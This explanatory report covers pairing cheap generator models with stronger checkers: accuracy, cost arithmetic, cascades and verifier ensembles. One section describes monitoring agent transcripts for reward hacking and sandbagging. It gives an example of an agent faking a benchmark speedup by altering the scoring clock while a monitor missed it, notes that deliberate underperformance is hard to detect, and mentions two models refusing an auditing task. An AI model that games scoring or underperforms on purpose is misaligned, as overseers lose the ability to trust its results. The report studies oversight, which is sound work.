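| Share of attempts that the 15 models got right | How balanced accuracy changed as the checker's own ability rose |
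|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics, and stayed flat in the other two areas |
| 40–50% (medium) | rose in a nearly straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | rose steadily, then steeply among checkers that could solve about 90% of the problems |

On mathematics problems that the models as a group solved 20–30% of the time, Qwen3-32B succeeded about 60% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.7 as checkers. The researchers suggest that even the best of these models was not good enough at such problems for its extra ability to improve its checking. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy on them differed by about 0.1, so knowing the right answer is evidently not enough to find the flaw in a well-written wrong one.

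In these results, the small checker did about as well as the large one where neither helped much. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by measuring how far each raised the share of right answers when the system discarded the answers it rejected. The two were closest on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and on answers from strong generators, where neither raised the share by more than about 10 percentage points. Easy problems leave few errors to remove. On the hardest problems, neither model could tell right answers from wrong ones well, and both missed most of the strong generators' errors. On the reasoning problems, the smaller model caught slightly more of the strongest generator's errors than GPT-4o did, but both caught fewer than half.

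So a weak checker matches a strong one mainly where neither is very useful. The researchers recommend testing both on a labelled sample of the generator's answers and paying for the stronger one only if its balanced accuracy is clearly higher. A firm doing this should also compare both with using no checker, because a tie may mean that neither is worth running. The gains were largest for weak and middling generators, and Gemma2-9B almost caught up with the larger Gemma2-27B when GPT-4o checked both.

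### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

All 15 models are old by the standards of late 2026, but Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the study with the largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters, and with two smaller Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. The keep rate still rose on easier problems, and the catch rate still fell with stronger generators. The one difference was that the two long-reasoning models also caught more errors as problems got easier. Rewording the checkers' instructions, including telling them to solve the problem first, did not change the main pattern.

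The closest support from 2026 is *HALLMARK*, which tests how well language models detect references that are made up or contain false details. The false references from GPT-5.1 were the hardest for all three checking models, which caught between 66% and 73% of them. The same models caught at least 92% of the references that the researchers had designed to be deceptive. This fits the idea that a capable model's natural errors are harder to spot than errors made in other ways. But only 90 of the references came from GPT-5.1, so each model's detection rate on them could be off by about 10 points. The test also used only one generator, so it can't show what happens as generators improve.

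*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the decline as established, citing Zhou and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. But it draws a useful rule from the decline, which is to measure a checker's catch rate on the errors of the generator it will check, not on artificial mistakes or another model's errors. A checker may be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that a given generator tends to make.

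Current models show a different weakness when they check by writing programs, which is that they reject too much good work. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, write programs that decide whether an agent has completed its task. Depending on the model, the programs caught 79% to 96% of the bad work but accepted only 21% to 70% of the good work. On one group of tasks, programs by GPT-5.6 Sol blocked every attempt to cheat the check but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. A program written in advance has to allow for every acceptable way of doing the task. Chen and colleagues found much the same problem in the test suites that models wrote for code.

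*VerifierBench* ranks checkers, so it neither supports nor contradicts the finding about strong generators. That finding has a plausible mechanism and held up on the larger and longer-reasoning models of 2025, so it probably still holds. The size of the effect may have changed, however, and the error-detection rates of 17% and 68% may not apply to current checkers and generators.

### Looking for misconduct in agents' transcripts

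When the generator is an agent, its output may be a record of hundreds of commands and notes, and the checker may have to look for misconduct as well as mistakes. Two kinds of misconduct have received most of the attention. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring, without doing the work as intended. *Sandbagging* is performing badly on purpose.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, uses language models to search for both reward hacking and sandbagging. To test how well they do this, METR (2025) assembled MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and judged 1,014 of those to be harmless. METR tested its checkers only on the reviewed transcripts. The dataset includes 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking. METR found hardly any natural sandbagging,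 so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways and used those transcripts instead.

Each checker read a transcript in pieces and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. A common measure of such scores is how often a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the best checkers, this was 96% for reward hacking and 91% for sandbagging. To use the scores, someone has to choose a threshold above which a person reviews the transcript. METR estimated that its staff could handle the reviews if 5% of the harmless transcripts crossed the threshold (a keep rate of 95%). At that setting, the best checkers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

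Hiding the agent's written reasoning from the checker made little difference for reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect. METR's explanation is that reward hacking leaves traces in the agent's code, while an agent that underperforms on purpose may produce nothing that looks different from honest failure.

Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent told to speed up a program altered the scoring script's clock to make the program seem a thousand times faster, and described the change in a code comment. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

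A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* because METR had relied heavily on AI to read the agents' logs after the attack on Hugging Face. Their auditors ranged from GPT-5 nano, a very small model that METR had also used, to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Hall and Thompson kept METR's instructions nearly unchanged so that the results would be comparable. With the false alarm rate again at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task.

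A year of progress in the checkers therefore removed most of the misses for reward hacking but hardly any for sandbagging. The small gain on sandbagging resembles the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found on hard problems, though the cause is probably different. If a transcript contains no sign of sandbagging, no reader can find one, however capable. The transcripts in MALT date from 2025 or earlier, so an auditor like Astra was checking agents much weaker than itself. Its success on reward hacking is weak evidence of how well it would audit agents of its own generation.

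METR also warns that many of its prompted examples are obvious and that real sandbagging might be far harder to see. It doesn't regard good results on MALT as necessary or sufficient for detecting real risks.

### False alarms when misconduct is rare

How much a 5% false-alarm rate matters depends on how common misconduct is. Suppose a firm checks 100,000 transcripts and 1 in 1,000 is bad. A checker that catches 87% of bad transcripts flags 87 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 harmless transcripts, which is about 57 false alarms for every case it catches. If a person needs ten minutes to review each flagged transcript, finding those 87 takes about 850 hours.

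MALT can't show how common misconduct realistically is, because METR went looking for bad transcripts and produced many of them on request. Better figures exist for one model, OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks, though METR may have missed some cases. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, or roughly 30% of runs, possibly in part because agents could read the whole scoring function there. With the same checker and 100,000 transcripts, the outcomes would be as follows.

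| Share of transcripts that are bad | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87 | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 0.7% (o3 on HCAST) | 609 | 4,965 | 11% |
| 30% (o3 on RE-Bench, roughly) | 26,100 | 3,500 | 88% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows. For half of the flags to be real when 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to below 0.09% while the catch rate stayed the same. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more bad transcripts through. METR also noted that most checkers gave scores at or near 0 or 10 and very few in between, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

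Hall and Thompson faced the same trade-off when they tried to catch every bad transcript. The closer they came, the more false alarms they had to accept. They conclude that the models they tested can't feasibly be used to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is overall.

The second half of that conclusion holds only where misconduct is fairly common. If c is the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the estimate is

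share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − f) / (c − f).

At 1 bad transcript in 1,000, the checker flags 5.08% of all transcripts, and the estimate depends entirely on the 0.08 percentage points above the 5% false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.1% but the formula assumed 5%, the estimate would be 0.22%, more than twice the right answer. METR's 1,014 harmless transcripts are enough to measure a 5% rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points either way. An error of that size would be many times larger than an estimate of 0.1%, but it would move an estimate of 30% by only about one point.

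These results are better for people who only want clean output. In the first row of the table, 13 bad transcripts remain among the almost 95,000 that the checker accepted, an error rate of about 0.014%, compared with 0.1% before the check. A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable when the generator can try again, but it becomes a serious problem when a person has to look at every alarm.

### Training a small model to check

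Most of these tests used general-purpose models instructed to check something. A firm that wants a cheap checker could instead train a small model for the job. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters this way, using only 1,000 examples. The resulting checkers, called ThinkPRM, write out their reasoning about each step of a solution and mark the step correct or incorrect.

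To make the examples, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model check solutions to mathematics problems. People had already labelled every step of these solutions. The researchers kept a check only if every mark agreed with the human labels and the check wasn't too long. Training the largest model on these examples took four and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

They tested the checkers on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The score, out of 100, is high only if a checker does both well. Every model improved, and the smallest gained more than 70 points. It must therefore have scored below 30 before training, partly because it often gave no usable verdict. Untrained models repeated themselves endlessly, ran out of space, or began solving the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution.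 So the small model partly learned to finish the check and state its verdict in the required form, which is valuable but different from learning to see errors it had previously overlooked.

Other comparisons suggest that it did learn more than this. Khalifa and colleagues also trained older-style checkers, which score each step without written reasoning, on a full set of 712,000 human-labelled steps. ThinkPRM used only about 8,000 labels and still beat them by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. In another test, checkers guided a 3-billion-parameter generator through 100 mathematics problems by choosing which partial solutions to continue. The generator did more than 7 percentage points better with the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM than with the best of the larger published checkers tested. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM, though trained only on mathematics, also helped a 32-billion-parameter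 generator with graduate-level physics questions, where it beat the older kind of checker by 8 points.

Within limits, training can make up for size. Among the trained models, larger ones did better only up to a point, and the 14-billion-parameter version beat both the smallest and the largest on ProcessBench. More importantly, the main comparisons include no frontier model, so they show that a small trained checker can beat an untrained one of the same size and some larger specialised ones, but not that it can replace the strongest general model available. Label quality also mattered. When the researchers selected training examples only by whether the final verdict was right, the checker did worse, even with nearly twice as many examples. Training a small checker this way still requires people, or another reliable source, to mark individual steps first.

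*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a more recent review of research on unreliable checkers, suggests that specialised checkers are more accurate overall than general models but tend to reject right answers that appear in an unfamiliar form. On hard items, accuracy fell by about 20 points for general models and about 8 for the best systems. The review also reports that a general model checking answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, had a catch rate of 66% and a keep rate of 84%. AceMath-7B-RM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score mathematics, had a catch rate of 98% and a keep rate of 61%.

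With 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, the general model would leave a residual error of about 9% and throw away 130 right answers. AceMath, the specialised checker, would leave less than 1% and throw away 314. But AceMath's catch rate was measured on wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting solutions, and these may be much easier to catch than a strong generator's own errors. If the rate holds for those errors too, AceMath would probably be the better choice for a firm that can generate many answers and discard most of them.

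## The cost and reliability of a cheap generator with a stronger checker

A firm that draws many answers and discards most of them pays for the discarded ones too. How much it pays depends on how often the checker accepts. Let p be the generator's accuracy, k the checker's keep rate and d its catch rate (c in the earlier formula). The chance of acceptance adds the right answers that the checker keeps to the wrong ones that it misses:

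A = pk + (1 − p)(1 − d),

and the residual error is, as before, the wrong part of that sum:

residual error = (1 − p)(1 − d) / A.

Now suppose that the system asks for a new answer after every rejection and stops at the first acceptance. If every attempt passes with probability A, this takes 1/A attempts on average. Each attempt costs one generation, g, and one check, v, so

cost per accepted answer = (g + v) / A.

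In the running example, the generator is right 80% of the time and the checker has a keep rate of 0.9 and a catch rate of 0.6, so A is 0.8 and each accepted answer takes an average of 1.25 attempts. If a cheap answer costs 1, a check by the strong model costs 4, and an answer written by the strong model costs 10, the pair costs 5/0.8 = 6.25 per accepted answer. This is 37.5% less than using the strong model alone, and the pair remains cheaper as long as a check costs less than 7.

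A checker that catches every wrong answer can still be too expensive if it rejects many correct ones. On one group of tasks in *VerifierBench*, checking programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. With that keep rate and a catch rate of 100%, an accepted answer in the example would cost about 27. The formula includes only model charges. Slides on cost optimisation from UT Austin also divide by the number of accepted results, but they include queueing, human review and rework in the cost.

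### Whether a 10% error rate is worth the saving

The pair's residual error is 10%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the strong model would have been wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose the strong model alone is wrong 5% of the time, and we measure the loss from each wrong answer in the same units as the prices.

| Arrangement | Price per answer | Wrong answers | Total cost if an error costs 20 | If an error costs 60 | If an error costs 200 |
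|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, unchecked | 1 | 20% | 5 | 13 | 41 |
| Cheap model with strong checker | 6.25 | 10% | 8.25 | 12.25 | 26.25 |
| Strong model alone | 10 | 5% | 11 | 13 | 20 |

The pair is the best choice only when an error costs between 52.5 and 75 times as much as a cheap answer. If an error costs less than that, the firm should skip the check, and if it costs more, the firm should pay for the strong model. The pair is never the best choice if the strong model is wrong less than about 3% of the time.

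The range depends on the price of the check. If a check cost 2 instead of 4, the pair would be best when an error costs between 27.5 and 125. So even with a saving of 37.5% over the strong model, a firm needs at least a rough idea of what its errors cost before it can choose.

### Redrawing when the generator keeps failing the same questions

The calculation so far assumes that every attempt at every question has the same 20% chance of being wrong. Under that assumption, the residual error stays at 10% however often the system redraws. But a generator with 80% accuracy might always answer the same 80% of questions correctly and always fail the other 20%.

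Suppose it does, and that the checker judges each new attempt afresh. Out of 1,000 questions, the checker accepts 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones in the first round, as before. The remaining 200 questions go back to the generator, which can answer 80 of them but not the other 120.

| Round | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share wrong in this round | Share wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
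| 1 | 720 | 80 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 72 | 48 | 40% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 7 | 29 | 80% | 16.4% |
| Until every question has an accepted answer | 800 | 200 | | 20% |

By the end, the error rate is back to 20%, the same as the unchecked generator's, but each answer has cost about 6.9 instead of 1. Each new attempt at a question that the generator can't answer gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the checker rejected those 120 wrong answers every time, the system would keep redrawing forever unless someone had set a limit.

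Real generators fall in between. If k and d are the same for every question, any mixture of easy and hard questions on which the generator averages 80% accuracy gives a residual error between 10% and 20%. If the generator is always right on 60% of questions and right half the time on the other 40%, the residual error is 12.3%.

A small test in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) shows both kinds of failure. Several of Anthropic's models decided ten invented car-insurance claims, twice each. Haiku 4.5, the cheapest, got four claims right both times, three wrong both times, and three right only once. Generating more answers and selecting among them with a good checker could correct the last three. It might only add to the cost for the three that Haiku got wrong both times.

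Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), when many researchers hoped that cheap models could match expensive ones by trying often enough. The checkers were the unit tests that come with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. The study used extended versions of both collections, which include many more tests, to identify accepted programs that were wrong. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned every number into a whole number and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

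The researchers drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share of the weaker models' programs were wrong. This higher residual error is compatible with the finding that a weak generator's errors are easier to catch, because a check can catch a larger share of a weak model's errors than of a strong model's and still leave more uncaught.

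Redrawing can't lower the residual error, so that error limits how accurate the pair can be. If a strong model's single answers are right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model will never match it, even with unlimited free attempts. In the running example, the limit is 90%, which is too low to match a strong model that is right 95% of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked when the system should stop trying. They gave it 1 point for a right program and 0 for none, and deducted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong program that passed. They deducted nothing for extra attempts. With a 4-point deduction, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown, and with a high enough deduction it was best not to try at all. The system finished easy tasks within a few attempts, and the harder tasks that remained produced more wrong programs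 that passed, much as in the table above. This increase was steep for Llama-3.1-70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

These results are from 2024, the models and tests are now old, and the tests were a fixed program rather than a stronger model. The ceiling still applies because it follows from arithmetic, but its height depends on the checker. With a catch rate of 0.99 and a limit of three attempts, the residual error in the example would be about 0.7%, even if the generator always failed the same questions. The researchers left open how the results would change if models wrote the tests, but warned that such tests might reject correct programs and could put weak models further behind.

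A firm that doesn't know which kind of errors its generator makes can send each rejected question straight to the strong model instead of redrawing. In the example, this costs 5 for every question plus 10 for the one in five that the checker rejects, or 7 on average. The final errors are the 8% of questions where the checker missed a wrong answer, plus the rejected questions that the strong model also gets wrong. If it fails a tenth of those, the total is 10%. This costs slightly more than redrawing does in the best case, but the error rate doesn't rise if the cheap model keeps failing the same questions.

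### What the pairing has saved in tests

Zhou and colleagues report one of the most favourable results for cheap generators. On 181 mathematics problems, the small model Gemma2-9B was right 10.3 percentage points less often than Gemma2-27B. Having GPT-4o check both models' answers narrowed the gap to 2.5 points, a 75.7% reduction.

Their measure takes repeated failures into account. For each problem, they calculated the share of right answers among those the checker accepted, then averaged these shares over all problems. The result is close to how often a user would get a right answer by redrawing until the checker accepted one. A problem that the generator always fails counts as a failure, however many of its other answers the checker sorts correctly.

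But the 181 problems were those that the 15 models in the study solved 70–80% of the time, a range that leaves a checker plenty of errors to remove and enough right answers to keep. On the full sets of problems, checking closed 30–50% of the gap for most pairs of generators. GPT-4o also checked the answers of both Gemma models, so a firm choosing the smaller one would save only the difference in price between two small generators. GPT-4o's checks may well cost more than running either generator.

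A fairer comparison is with GPT-4o answering by itself. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which a weak generator checked by GPT-4o was as accurate as GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o used 193 tokens as the checker, about 60% fewer than the 483 it used as the generator. The ratio of 193 to 483 is close to the ratio of 4 to 10 in the running example.

Counting only the tokens GPT-4o writes leaves out the tokens it reads, the weak model's work and any repeated attempts. To see how much these could matter, suppose that one check takes 193 tokens, the problem is 100 tokens long, the weak model's answer is 500 tokens long, and the weak model costs a tenth as much per token as GPT-4o. Suppose also that reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, as in the Claude prices Lehrburger lists. The table gives each cost as a multiple of the price of one token written by GPT-4o.

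| What the count includes | Pair | GPT-4o alone | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written by GPT-4o | 193 | 483 | 60% |
| And tokens read by GPT-4o | 313 | 503 | 38% |
| And the weak model's work | 365 | 503 | 27% |
| And 1.25 attempts per accepted answer | 456 | 503 | 9% |

The saving would be larger if the weak model were cheaper or the strong model's solution were longer. But a firm that saw only the first row would badly overestimate the saving.

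Checking an agent adds a further expense, because the checker may have to read a very long record. A model that continues its own work can reuse text it has already processed through prompt caching, and Lehrburger's price list charges a tenth of the usual rate for reused text. Other models can't use that cache (Martin, 2026, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*), so a checker that runs on a different model has to process the whole record at full price the first time.

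### Advice on request

Anthropic's advisor tool, released in April 2026, avoids paying for a check on every output because the cheap model controls when to call the stronger one, the advisor. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* explains that the cheap model sends an empty request, and the system forwards the full record of the task, including the instructions and every result so far. The advisor has no tools. It returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and the cheap model carries on. The advisor must be at least as capable as the model it advises.

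This is much cheaper than compulsory checking. If the cheap model in the running example asked about one question in five, and advice cost as much as a check, the average price would be 1.8 instead of 6.25, plus the cost of any rework. But if the cheap model asks about only a share s of the questions it would get wrong, and the advice fixes a share h of those, then

final error = (1 − p)(1 − sh),

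assuming that advice never spoils a right answer. With an accuracy of 80% and a perfect advisor, a model that asked about half of its errors would still be wrong 10% of the time. That is no better than compulsory checking by a checker that misses 40% of errors.

Anthropic published three sets of results at the launch, using Opus 4.6 as the advisor. Haiku 4.5's score on BrowseComp rose from 19.7% to 41.2%, measured on 1,266 problems with one attempt each. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher and cost less with the advisor than alone on BrowseComp and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks in a command-line environment. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet gained 2.7 percentage points and cost 11.9% less per task.

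The last comparison changed more than whether Sonnet had an advisor. With the advisor, Sonnet also received special instructions and could not reason at length before acting, as it could when working alone. Turning off the reasoning probably accounts for some of the saving. The instructions may account for some of the gain, although Sonnet might have gained more if it had kept its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Claude models explained* has since reported results for newer models: Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor scores within 10% of Fable 5 alone on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems, for 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts the score at about 92% of Fable 5's and says that Sonnet consulted Fable roughly once per task. These figures all come from Anthropic, which sells both models, and they imply that each solved problem costs about a third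 less than with Fable 5 alone.

Lehrburger's insurance test also comes from Anthropic, but its results are less favorable. It used Opus 5 as the advisor and measured how often each arrangement reached the right decision in 20 attempts, two for each of the ten claims. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much work a model puts into a task.

| Arrangement | Right decisions out of 20 | Cost per claim |
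|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 1.9 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus advisor | 16 | 11.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 17 | 5.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus advisor | 16 | 6.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 20 | 5.0 cents |
| Opus 5, low effort | 20 | 12.1 cents |

Haiku improved with the advisor but cost more than twice as much as Sonnet at medium effort, which made no mistakes. The extra cost probably comes from the insurer's manual, which makes up most of the roughly 13,000 tokens of fixed instructions sent with every claim. At Opus's listed price, reading those instructions once costs about 6.5 cents, more than Sonnet's entire bill. The launch announcement attributed the savings to short advice, typically 400–700 tokens, but in this test the advisor's reading probably cost more than its writing.

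The cheap models got the claims right when they asked for advice. Their remaining mistakes were on borderline cases that they decided alone. Lehrburger writes that relying on a cheap model to spot the hard cases "demands the very judgment it's missing". The suggested remedy is to base the decision to consult on something outside the model, such as the size of the payout or a fraud score. With ten claims and two trials, the difference between scores of 16 and 17 means nothing, and Lehrburger recommends about fifty cases and five trials before making a real decision. The models' failure to ask for advice on borderline cases is more informative than the scores, because Anthropic's technical documentation describes the same pattern.

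According to Anthropic, models often consult the advisor too rarely, especially on coding tasks. When Haiku had not asked by its second turn, a short reminder raised the share of tasks it completed by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's performance. Stricter instructions requiring Haiku to consult the advisor before changing any file raised its success on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered it on web searches by about 4 points. Asking too early can also reduce performance. Where models normally first asked at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had little information to work with.

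The documentation also suggests telling the cheap model to consult the advisor before it declares a task finished. This makes a check that was available on request nearly compulsory, and it brings back much of the cost the arrangement was meant to avoid. The advice takes 1,400–1,800 tokens, including the advisor's reasoning, and 4,200–5,900 on a set of hard problems. In a test with 40 cases per setting, a cap of 2,048 tokens cut this to about a seventh without a detectable loss of quality, though a test of that size could miss a moderate loss.

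Before building a pair, a firm should also test the strong model alone at lower effort settings. Martin reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort on a coding benchmark for a third of the cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 scored about 53% for $0.30 a question at low effort and about 61% for $2.23 at the highest. In the running example, there would be no reason to use a pair if a lower setting cut the strong model's price from 10 to 6 and left it at least as accurate as the pair.

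### More attempts or more checks

A firm with a fixed budget can spend it on more answers or on checking each answer more thoroughly. In the running example, 10 units will pay for either two answers with one check each or one answer with two checks. The second option costs at most 9. Suppose that the system accepts an answer only when every check approves it, and that the checker's slips are independent across repeated checks.

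| Use of the budget | Questions answered | Wrong, if errors fall evenly | Wrong, if the generator always fails the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two answers, one check each | 92–96% | 10% | 13.9% |
| One answer, two checks | 68% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The firm can get more answers by generating more attempts, and it can reduce the errors among the answers it accepts by running more checks. How much a second check helps depends heavily on whether its mistakes are independent of the first's. If the checker misses the same errors every time, a second check adds cost without catching any more of them.

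*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) looks for the best way to divide a growing budget between generating solutions and checking them. It covers checkers that write out their reasoning, and it varies both the number of solutions and the number of checks on each solution. It concludes that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks.

If these rates are exponents, as they usually are in such scaling laws, and checking uses most of the budget, then a firm with 100 times the budget should generate about 16 to 22 times as many solutions and run 5 to 6 times as many checks on each. A firm that has only a few candidate solutions should usually generate more of them before adding more checks. This rule is about how to spend a growing budget on finding right answers. A firm whose errors are very costly, and which can leave some questions unanswered, has reason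 to spend more on checking than the rule suggests.

### Waiting for the verdict

Checking also takes time. When errors fall evenly in the running example, one question in five needs a second round of generating and checking, and one in 25 needs a third. The system can shorten the wait by generating several answers at once and checking them in parallel, but some of those answers may be unnecessary, which adds to the cost.

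With the advisor tool, the cheap model's output stops while the advisor works, and the advice arrives all at once. A long pause can also raise the price. Martin explains that saved text normally expires after five minutes, so if a check delays an agent for longer than that, the agent has to process its whole record again at 1.25 times the normal input price.

Checking can cost less when nobody needs the results immediately. Anthropic charges half price for requests that it may process at any time within 24 hours, which suits an overnight review of the day's output. However, a request can't use the result of another in the same batch, so a replacement for a rejected answer has to wait for the next batch.

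## Using several checkers, and why they miss the same errors

A firm that can't afford an expensive check on every output can use a cascade. A cheap checker first scores each output between 0 and 1. The firm rejects outputs that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a more expensive checker, which may be a stronger model, a test or a person.

### Where to put the thresholds

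*When to Trust the Cheap Check* proves that no policy using the score alone can beat two well-placed thresholds, provided that the scores are *calibrated*. This means that 70% of the outputs with a score of 0.7 are right, and likewise for every other score. Suppose that the expensive check costs 1, accepting a wrong answer costs 20, and rejecting a right one costs 5. The expected costs for an output with score w are then

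accept: 20(1 − w); reject: 5w; use the expensive check: 1.

As the score rises, the expected loss from accepting falls and the expected loss from rejecting rises, while the price of the expensive check stays the same. Rejecting is the best choice below 0.2, accepting is best above 0.95, and the expensive check is best in between. If accepting a wrong answer loses a times the price of the check and rejecting a right one loses b times that price, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/a and the lower is 1/b. The middle range disappears when mistakes do little harm. For example, if both kinds of mistake lose 1.5 times the price of the check, the better of accepting and rejecting never has an expected loss above 0.75 times that price, so the check isn't worth buying.

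If a generator is right 80% of the time, a checker that scores every answer 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but can still be useless, because the system has to send every answer on. The checker also needs to be *sharp*, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. Suppose it scored three quarters of the answers 0.99 and the rest 0.23, and was still calibrated. The system would send on only that last quarter, and the average cost per answer would fall from 1 to 0.4.

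Few real checkers are calibrated, so the paper also offers an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds during use. The user sets separate limits on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without an expensive check and the share of right answers that it rejects without one. Whenever the expensive check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers it slightly if not. With a limit of 5%, each step up is 19 times as large as a step down, so the threshold settles where about one wrong answer in 20 scores above it. The lower threshold responds to right answers in the same way.

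A system that never rechecks its confident verdicts can't detect errors in them. The algorithm therefore sends a small random sample of them to the expensive checker. If it audits one in ten, each audited case counts ten times in the adjustment, because it represents itself and nine unaudited cases.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions and any cheap checker, however bad, but it allows a margin above the limit that shrinks slowly as wrong answers accumulate. With an audit rate of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 10 percentage points after 10,000 wrong answers, so a limit of 5% guarantees only that the actual rate stays below about 15%. Getting the margin down to 1 point takes about a million wrong answers. In the experiments, with both limits set at 5%, the actual rates ended much closer to the limits, between 4.3% and 5.4%.

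The limits apply to the average over all questions, so errors could still be concentrated in one subject. The theory also assumes the expensive checker is always right. If another model fills that role, the guarantee covers only how often the system disagrees with that model.

In one experiment, a model filled in small sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and the system checked each digit.

| Arrangement | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
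|---|---|---|
| Cheap checker only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Cascade, both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Cascade, both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Expensive check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With limits of 1%, the cascade needed 46% fewer expensive checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the cascade reached 60% accuracy with 2 expensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. The cheap checker's scores were less decisive on those problems. A cascade therefore tends to save least on hard questions, where a firm would most like to avoid paying.

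### Votes and weights

A firm can also run several checkers on every output and combine their scores. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, 33 checkers with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored them, and Weaver returned the answer with the highest combined score.

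The success rates of these checkers differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points, and a plain average gives the worst checker as much weight as the best. Using the full answer key to set the weights raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points over the plain average. But checkers are unnecessary when the full answer key is available, and the same weighting methods did far worse with labels for only 1% of the data.

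Weaver instead estimates how accurate the checkers are from how often they agree. Suppose half of all answers are right, and checkers A, B and C do better than chance and err independently. Suppose also that each checker is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then A must be 90% accurate, B 80% and C 70%, because no other accuracies produce those figures. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem for all its checkers at once, after discarding the least useful ones. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate what share of the answers is right.

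The method can go badly wrong if checkers share errors. Suppose B and C are copies of one model that is 70% accurate, while A is still 90% accurate. B and C agree on every answer, and each agrees with A on 66%. The same calculation then gives an accuracy of 100% for the copies and only 66% for A. With 33 checkers, a pair of copies would distort the estimates less, but any group of checkers with the same weaknesses will look more reliable than it is.

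The assumption of independent errors is surely false for Weaver's checkers, yet the system worked well. Across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, Llama's first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, and the most common of its 100 answers was right 72.2% of the time. A plain average of ten highly ranked checkers chose a right answer 69.1% of the time, while Weaver did so 87.7% of the time. A perfect checker would have reached 91.9%. But adding checkers helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

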